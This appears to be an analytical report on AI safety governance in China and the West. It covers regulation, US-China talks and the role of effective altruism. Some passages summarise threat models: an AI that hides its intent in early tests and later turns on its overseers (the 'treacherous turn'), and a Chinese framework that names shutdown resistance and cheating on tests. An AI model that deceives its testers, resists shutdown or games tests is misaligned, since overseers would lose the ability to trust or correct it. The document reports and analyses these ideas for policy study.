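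The most quoted figures on the wider public's views come from the polling company Ipsos. In 2024, 83% of its Chinese respondents and 39% of its American respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question was also about products, so someone who likes a translation app could agree and still fear a future system that escapes control.

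Surveys of researchers are older and mostly about timing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Asian respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and North Americans in about 74. The study grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, so some in the Asian group were probably working in American laboratories.

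Answers to identical questions can be hard to compare across countries. A Chinese version that uses *anquan* may make people think of fraud or public order where an English reader thinks of accidents. People also answer partly according to how much they trust their government, and some Chinese respondents may be cautious about criticising a technology that the state promotes. The surveys show that optimism about AI is common among Chinese respondents and goes together with strong support for regulation, but they provide little evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers believe.

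### Four systems of rules

The table compares the main rules for general-purpose models in late 2026.

| | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that come first | Political content and social stability, then privacy, discrimination and fraud | Cyberattacks, weapons and other threats to national security | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control | Health, safety and rights; for the largest models, also weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control |
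| Who must act | Companies that offer AI to the public | Mostly developers that volunteer, plus large developers under some state laws | Developers that agree to testing | Every provider of a general-purpose model, with more duties for the largest |
| Before or after release | Before launch for public chatbots, then regular updates of the tests | Voluntary tests before release | Voluntary tests before release, and research afterwards | Both |
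| Enforcement | The CAC can refuse to clear a service | Federal promises have no legal force; states can impose fines | No frontier AI law | The Commission can demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines |

Of the four, only China and the EU have binding national or union-wide rules on general-purpose models, and they use them for different purposes. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break its rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents.

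According to estimates cited by ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese model had passed that limit by October 2026, but not the higher one in China's draft export rules. A Chinese developer could therefore have to give European officials a more thorough account of catastrophic risks than it has to give the CAC. A general AI law in China might change this. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature put AI legislation on its 2026 work plan but had published no official draft.

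American rules depend much more on the developers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord is similar to the promises Chinese companies made through the AI Industry Alliance, except that the American companies agreed to outside checks. New York's law on large developers takes effect in January 2027, and California already has one.

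American developers disagree about how fast to go. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Chinese developers have less reason to make an appeal like Amodei's. A company that trails by several months would gain if the leaders slowed down, but it would look self-interested if it asked them to.

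### Differences of words and differences of substance

Some of the apparent gap between China and the West comes from vocabulary. The Chinese phrase "keeping AI under human control" overlaps with "alignment" but is broader and can include political control. Both sides can use "AGI" to mean a system that does human work. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the Asia Society collection, points out that Xi's concern with risks inside and outside AI systems resembles the Western division between misalignment and misuse. TC260's framework now describes shutdown resistance and cheating on tests in terms that a Western safety researcher would recognise.

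The largest substantive difference is in the treatment of political content. No Western government in the table tests a chatbot's political answers before launch. Sheehan and Singer find that Chinese experts are increasingly worried about misuse of open models and loss of control, but China's binding rules still focus on content.

China and the West also differ in how much outsiders can check, because Western companies and evaluators publish more about their safety rules and about named models. However, the EU differs from the United States and the United Kingdom as much as from China in its power to act against a dangerous model.

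Leaders' statements are a misleading guide to who is more willing to accept limits. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi urged safety coordination and Trump opposed global rules that could restrict AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But Beijing gives up less by supporting global rules, because strict limits on the most advanced models would affect American companies first. China's proposed export controls are a better guide to how it treats its own leading models, and they would let companies publish weights with an automatic licence.

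### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi used his Shanghai speech to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries had founded the day before. WAICO is headquartered in Shanghai, and its reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

China's pledges to developing countries were mostly about access to AI. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, over five years China will offer 5,000 places on training programmes, set up centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather warning system. These measures do not include testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

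Graylin describes two readings of WAICO. In the first, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO does much the same work as a fund the UN secretary-general has proposed, and the two could merge their programmes. He thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that earlier Chinese attempts to found technology bodies had not been very successful. She considers this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign up.

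### What the US–China talks have tested

According to a former American official quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Beijing resented the chip controls and at first showed little interest in discussing AI with the Biden administration, but later decided it had little to lose by talking. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that when the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

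The official talks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would work out how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Graylin later found Chinese officials more willing to discuss this kind of misuse than loss of control.

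Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first session on AI in September, during a round of trade talks. The arrangement gives AI a regular place in meetings that both governments want to continue. It also puts trade officials in charge of a technical subject, alongside an unsettled dispute over chips.

Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one keeps "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes Beijing's foreign ministry as saying that it respected the American wording.

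The US and Chinese governments have published much less about how the channel will work. Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the technical talks due that month took place.

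Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen produced another agreement on human control of AI, which the two sides described differently. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A general commitment to human control could still let an army delegate a great deal to AI, depending on what counts as control.

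Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Zeng and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

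Chinese experts have practical ideas for cooperation. Several people volunteered to Graylin that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at one session proposed that countries keep their own laws but agree on common terms for incidents and on when to report them. Their model was the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea, which worked between adversaries. But the people Graylin met doubted that Washington would keep its promises. His list of what they most wanted from the United States began with removing companies from its restriction lists, and none of the main requests concerned safety.

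So far, the talks have tested whether the two governments will meet and can agree on general wording. Neither government is known to have used them to warn the other about one of its own country's models. That would be a much harder test, because the government giving the warning would have to admit a failure by a leading company of its own and might reveal what the model can do.

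## Where Chinese concern about AI catastrophe came from, and the part played by effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2010, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It has funded much of the Western work on AI safety. Several of China's leading scientists fear an AI catastrophe, although EA seems to have only a small following there. China therefore looks like a good test of the view, sometimes taken by critics, that this fear is unique to the movement.

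The link between EA and AI safety could be contingent, meaning that things could have been otherwise, in three senses:

- Historical: people would have come to worry about AI catastrophe even if EA had never existed.
- Institutional: the work could get its money and staff from somewhere else.
- Logical: the arguments still hold for someone who rejects EA's ethics.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, EA might have started the field, but governments could now run it without EA's money.

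### EA's ties to Western AI safety

Effective altruism's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's co-founders, joined OpenAI's board.

Anthropic's early circle had even closer ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz was among the company's first investors. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of EA's most prominent donors, invested about $500 million from his cryptocurrency businesses, which collapsed later that year. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Amodei has said she does not identify with the term "effective altruism".

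In November 2023 four OpenAI directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of them had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of a leading EA charity. These ties do not prove that EA motivated the dismissal, because the directors said that Altman had not been candid with them.

Critics also see EA behind American legislation. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. A year later California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

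These ties explain why people suspect that the whole field has a single source, but they aren't evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Huang Tiejun and the paper of 2021

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who now chairs the state-backed laboratory BAAI, published a newspaper essay in January 2015 on whether people could build a "super brain". He saw no fundamental barrier and expected to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass us. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three leading researchers, describes him as mostly hopeful. He thought such a machine might be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted it could bring angels or devils. He ended by quoting the British mathematician Alan Turing, who died more than half a century before effective altruism began.

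Six years later, Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues examined the dangers in detail in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the subject. Gao was an influential co-author, having lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

The paper identifies three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. It then likens people to an employer and an advanced AI to an agent acting on the employer's behalf. An AI that can plan may behave differently once it is stronger, so good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

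Much of what follows comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Huang and his colleagues use Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the point at which an AI that has overtaken people may stop obeying them. They also adopt his four ways of choosing an AI's motives:

- Give it explicit rules or goals.
- Limit its ambitions to a narrow range.
- Start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable, then make it more intelligent.
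- Specify a process by which the AI works out for itself what it ought to do.

Like Bostrom, they conclude that catastrophe is the default result of an intelligence explosion, a process in which an AI improves itself faster and faster.

Huang's paper takes most of its argument about superintelligence from Bostrom, but only three of its 23 references are Western works about the dangers of advanced AI: Bostrom's book, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Four other references are to Huang's own work.

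The borrowing also seems hasty in places. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Huang and his colleagues call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give an AI human values, then suggest a paragraph later that only a complete simulation of the brain would work. They appear to have been surveying a foreign debate more than defending a position in it. They complained that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to its safety, so they did not think they spoke for their profession.

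The money, on the other hand, was Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Engineering supported the paper through a consulting project on AI security.

### Chinese concerns with other roots

Zhang Bo, who helped set up an AI research group at Tsinghua University in 1978, approached AI risk as an engineer. He has long argued that neural networks are fragile, hard to explain and hard to control. In a 2022 speech, he said researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control while the machines were still rudimentary.

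Zhang's argument does not depend on superintelligence, and it leads to different priorities. In the same speech, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has some commercial interest in the subject.

Liu Yidong (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote about technologies that could endanger all of humanity. He used the term *zhihui zhishi*, roughly "knowledge that brings ruin", and argued that every defence against such technologies had serious gaps. His institute paid for the research. His ideas could well have originated in China, but they concern advanced technology in general, so they are weaker evidence of home-grown concern about AI.

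Other Chinese authors drew on foreign ideas that have little to do with EA. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, which DigiChina translated in 2019, traced public fear of AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. Science fiction and famous physicists reached far more Chinese readers than EA did.

### Yao, Xue and Zeng

Three other scientists, none of whom depended on EA for a job or a reputation, brought the concern to an international audience. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has spoken to the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction.

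Several of the documents they signed did have EA connections. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua.

That October, Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao was one of the main conveners, and Xue signed two of the first three statements from the series. A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which began with a large Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, helped organise the first meeting. Signing a statement does not show that a scientist shared the organiser's philosophy or knew who funded the meeting.

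The three also spoke and worked on the subject in China. In 2021, a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Yao said at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

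*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it unlikely that Huang, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave such warnings to impress foreigners, because they made most of their comments in Chinese to Chinese audiences. It considers it more plausible that some experts are motivated by a wish to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. Even then, those experts had to think that worrying about AI would make them look far-sighted.

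### Concordia AI's history

Concordia AI, formerly Concordia Consulting and known in Chinese as Anyuan, has the clearest connections to effective altruism of any Chinese organisation in this field. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025).

In 2018 he co-wrote a career guide for 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises people on how to do good through their work. *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018) observed that few people in EA knew much about China and suggested that some should become specialists on the country.

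Tse is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But he holds Chinese posts as well. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, the body through which Chinese developers made their safety promises. His staff have also done both Chinese and international work. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager, worked with the scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University and helped to write the international scientific report on AI safety, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

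Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise. Its sources of money are harder to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* mentions that Coefficient Giving has recently funded several organisations doing work in China, but this does not show that Concordia AI is one of them. A list of Concordia AI's donors and clients since it was founded would answer the question.

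EA organisations seem to have deliberately kept a low profile in China. An earlier version of the same guide, by Todd (2018), warned that broad outreach there carried significant risks. A commenter on the EA Forum, in *Question about contacting EAs in China*, claims that Todd's caution delayed most translations of EA texts into Chinese for years. If so, the movement's small following in China does not mean that it had little influence, because a few specialists could still introduce Chinese and Western scientists to each other.

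They also shaped what foreigners know. Tse and several colleagues helped translate Huang and Gao's paper into English. Jeffrey Ding brought Zhao Tingyang, a Chinese philosopher who wrote a long essay on superintelligence, to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?* while working at Bostrom's institute. Translators who care about AI catastrophe tend to choose authors who discuss it. Chinese scientists who find the idea silly are less likely to appear in English, so the concern may look more common from abroad than it is.

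### How China got its safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff. China signed the summit's declaration, and some Chinese experts wanted their country to have its own institute.

Singer and colleagues describe what happened next. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded to comments by Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, by welcoming the idea of a Chinese institute. In July the Party's Central Committee set the goal of a supervision system for AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began competing to become that institute, and websites appeared that were presented as belonging to a Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations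 that named a national research network.

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Two institutes that Xue and Yao lead hosted the event. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that China had established the association "with government support". She did not name the department involved, but Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the NDRC, the state planning agency.

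MIRI is encouraged that the association's leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, who have all warned that superhuman AI could be deadly. The English version of the launch document proposes early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. The Chinese version calls for warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions refer to existential risk, a term Bostrom popularized in the early 2000s.

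The government probably supported the association for a different reason than the scientists had for founding it. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a voice in international discussions. The association's design fits this view, since it represents China abroad and has no power over developers at home. State sponsorship therefore shows that officials found the scientists useful, but not that they shared the scientists' fears.

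### The claim on LessWrong

In April and May 2023, an author using the name Lao Mein gave a much bleaker picture in two LessWrong posts, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* and *AI Safety in China: Part 2*. LessWrong is a forum that hosted much of the early Western debate about AI danger. Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. In the second post, Lao Mein called effective altruism "a toxic brand" in China and urged safety researchers to dissociate themselves from it.

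Lao Mein, a pseudonymous author, cited almost no documents and described a background in small companies and one semester of graduate study. Nobody can check how many researchers Lao Mein knew, but readers can still test most of the claims fairly against later events.

| Claim in 2023 | Later and other evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 people had safety jobs, mostly expatriates and EAs | Plausible for full-time jobs, but it leaves out professors such as Huang and Zeng |
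| Chinese experts did not think the danger was real yet | Wrong about several leading ones |
| Without a change of approach, there would still be no field in five years | Chinese laboratories were publishing safety benchmarks and alignment research within about a year |
| EA was a toxic brand | Fits EA's low profile, but no survey has tested it |

The second claim was the first to look outdated. The extinction statement came out with Chinese signatures eight days after the second post, and a reader soon asked whether it changed Lao Mein's mind. In March, Huang had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models.

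The claim about EA's reputation is harder to judge, because Lao Mein and another commenter were each describing the people they happen to know. Lao Mein wrote that many Chinese people see volunteering and charity as naive, and distrust anyone who claims to act for the greater good. The other commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young people there with altruistic values. The commenter had recently talked about AI safety to a Chinese magazine, and the interview drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments.

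When Lao Mein's co-workers heard about the danger from AI, most said that it sounded interesting and that they might switch jobs if a company paid well for work on it. They did not deny the danger or play it down.

### Foreign money and Chinese law

Lao Mein also mentioned a single group doing technical work on alignment, CSAGI, whose founder, Zhu Xiaohu, paid for everything himself because he could not navigate Western non-profit funding. Someone replying on the group's behalf confirmed that it was short of money. The group was studying what happens to an AI's goals when the AI discovers that its picture of the world is wrong. Even this group had a link to Oxford, since Zhu had translated Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* into Chinese.

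Chinese law added to the difficulties caused by inexperience. The law on foreign non-governmental organisations, which took effect in January 2017, gives a foreign foundation two main ways to operate in the mainland. It can register an office with the police after finding an official Chinese sponsor, or it can run a temporary activity, normally for up to a year, through a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, a public institution or a registered social organisation, so an ordinary company does not qualify.

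Chinese people and organisations may not take money from a foreign non-profit to carry out its activities in the mainland unless the non-profit has used one of the two routes. Foreign non-profits may not fund political activities at all, and an official could easily classify a campaign to slow down AI as political.

Universities have more freedom because the law leaves exchanges between Chinese and foreign universities, and between scientific institutes, to separate rules. A Tsinghua professor can therefore write a paper with a colleague in Berkeley much more easily than a small independent group can accept a grant from California.

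The law helps explain why Chinese safety work developed in universities and state laboratories, and why China has few of the small donor-funded groups common in Berkeley and London. It also means the shortage of EA-funded groups in China is poor evidence that nobody there wanted the money.

### Whether the arguments need EA's ethics

The basic argument for worrying about AI catastrophe has few moral premises. AI systems may become more capable than people. They may act in ways their developers did not intend, or may help someone cause great harm, and the result could kill people alive today. An egoist, a nationalist, or a Party official who only wants the Party to stay in power could accept all of this. One of Lao Mein's readers pointed out that anything that threatens humanity's existence also threatens the Party's.

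*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the co-authors, and Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation.

Effective altruism's ethics affect how much priority people give to an unlikely disaster. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a thousand, then with about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million deaths, which already justifies a good deal of effort. Many effective altruists also count the future generations who would never be born, which makes the expected loss vastly larger and can put AI ahead of almost every present problem.

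Someone who leaves out future generations, or who distrusts small probabilities, can accept the danger and still deal with fraud first. CAICT did roughly this when it gave loss of control medium-low priority. So the claim that AI could be catastrophic doesn't logically depend on effective altruism, but the claim that preventing the catastrophe should come before nearly everything else depends on it more.

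### Whether others would pay

China offers good evidence for the institutional sense. State bodies funded Huang and Gao's paper and Liu's research. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of the country's largest groups of safety researchers, and its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. Western governments and companies now fund similar work.

Other funders can clearly keep the field going, but they may pay for chatbot tests and trips to summits before they pay for research on loss of control. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, yet BAAI, which he chairs, produces little safety research.

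### Whether the concern would have arisen without EA

The idea of AI catastrophe is older than effective altruism (EA). Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, and the British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, set out the danger at length in a 2006 chapter, which has been translated into Chinese. These texts are strong evidence that people could think of AI catastrophe without EA, though all of them are Western.

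The Chinese evidence adds much less than it first seems to, because Huang and Gao borrowed from Bostrom, Zeng signed a statement from an EA-funded organisation, and Tse had written for an EA careers service. Singer and colleagues present the Chinese association as a case of foreign ideas becoming established in another political system. An independent test would need scientists who reached the same conclusion without those texts and contacts.

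Not all Western influence came through effective altruism. Bostrom's book circulated far beyond effective altruist circles, and Turing and Asimov wrote before the movement began. Huang's 2015 essay shows that he was thinking independently about superhuman machines, although he was then more hopeful than afraid.

People who give EA more credit argue that without it the concern would have come later or taken another form. A delay is plausible, since EA donors supported the field when few others would, and Chinese experts started to build an institute only after Britain and the United States had theirs. But the delay might have been short. ChatGPT alarmed people around the world in late 2022, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks with no background in EA, left Google the next spring to warn about the dangers of AI.

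The stronger case is that Chinese concern would have taken another form without effective altruism (EA), because it did so wherever EA's contacts were weakest. Zhang Bo worried about unreliable machines, and regulators worried about political content. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) found that safety was rising among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to competition and technological progress. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Without EA, Chinese scientists might have focused on keeping technology controllable and said very little about extinction.

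Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Historians could look for Chinese texts from before 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, that discuss losing control of AI, and check what they cite. Funding records for the scientists' dialogues would show how much the dialogues depended on EA donors. Yao, Xue and Zeng could say what first persuaded them, though letters or lecture notes from the time would be more reliable than their memories.
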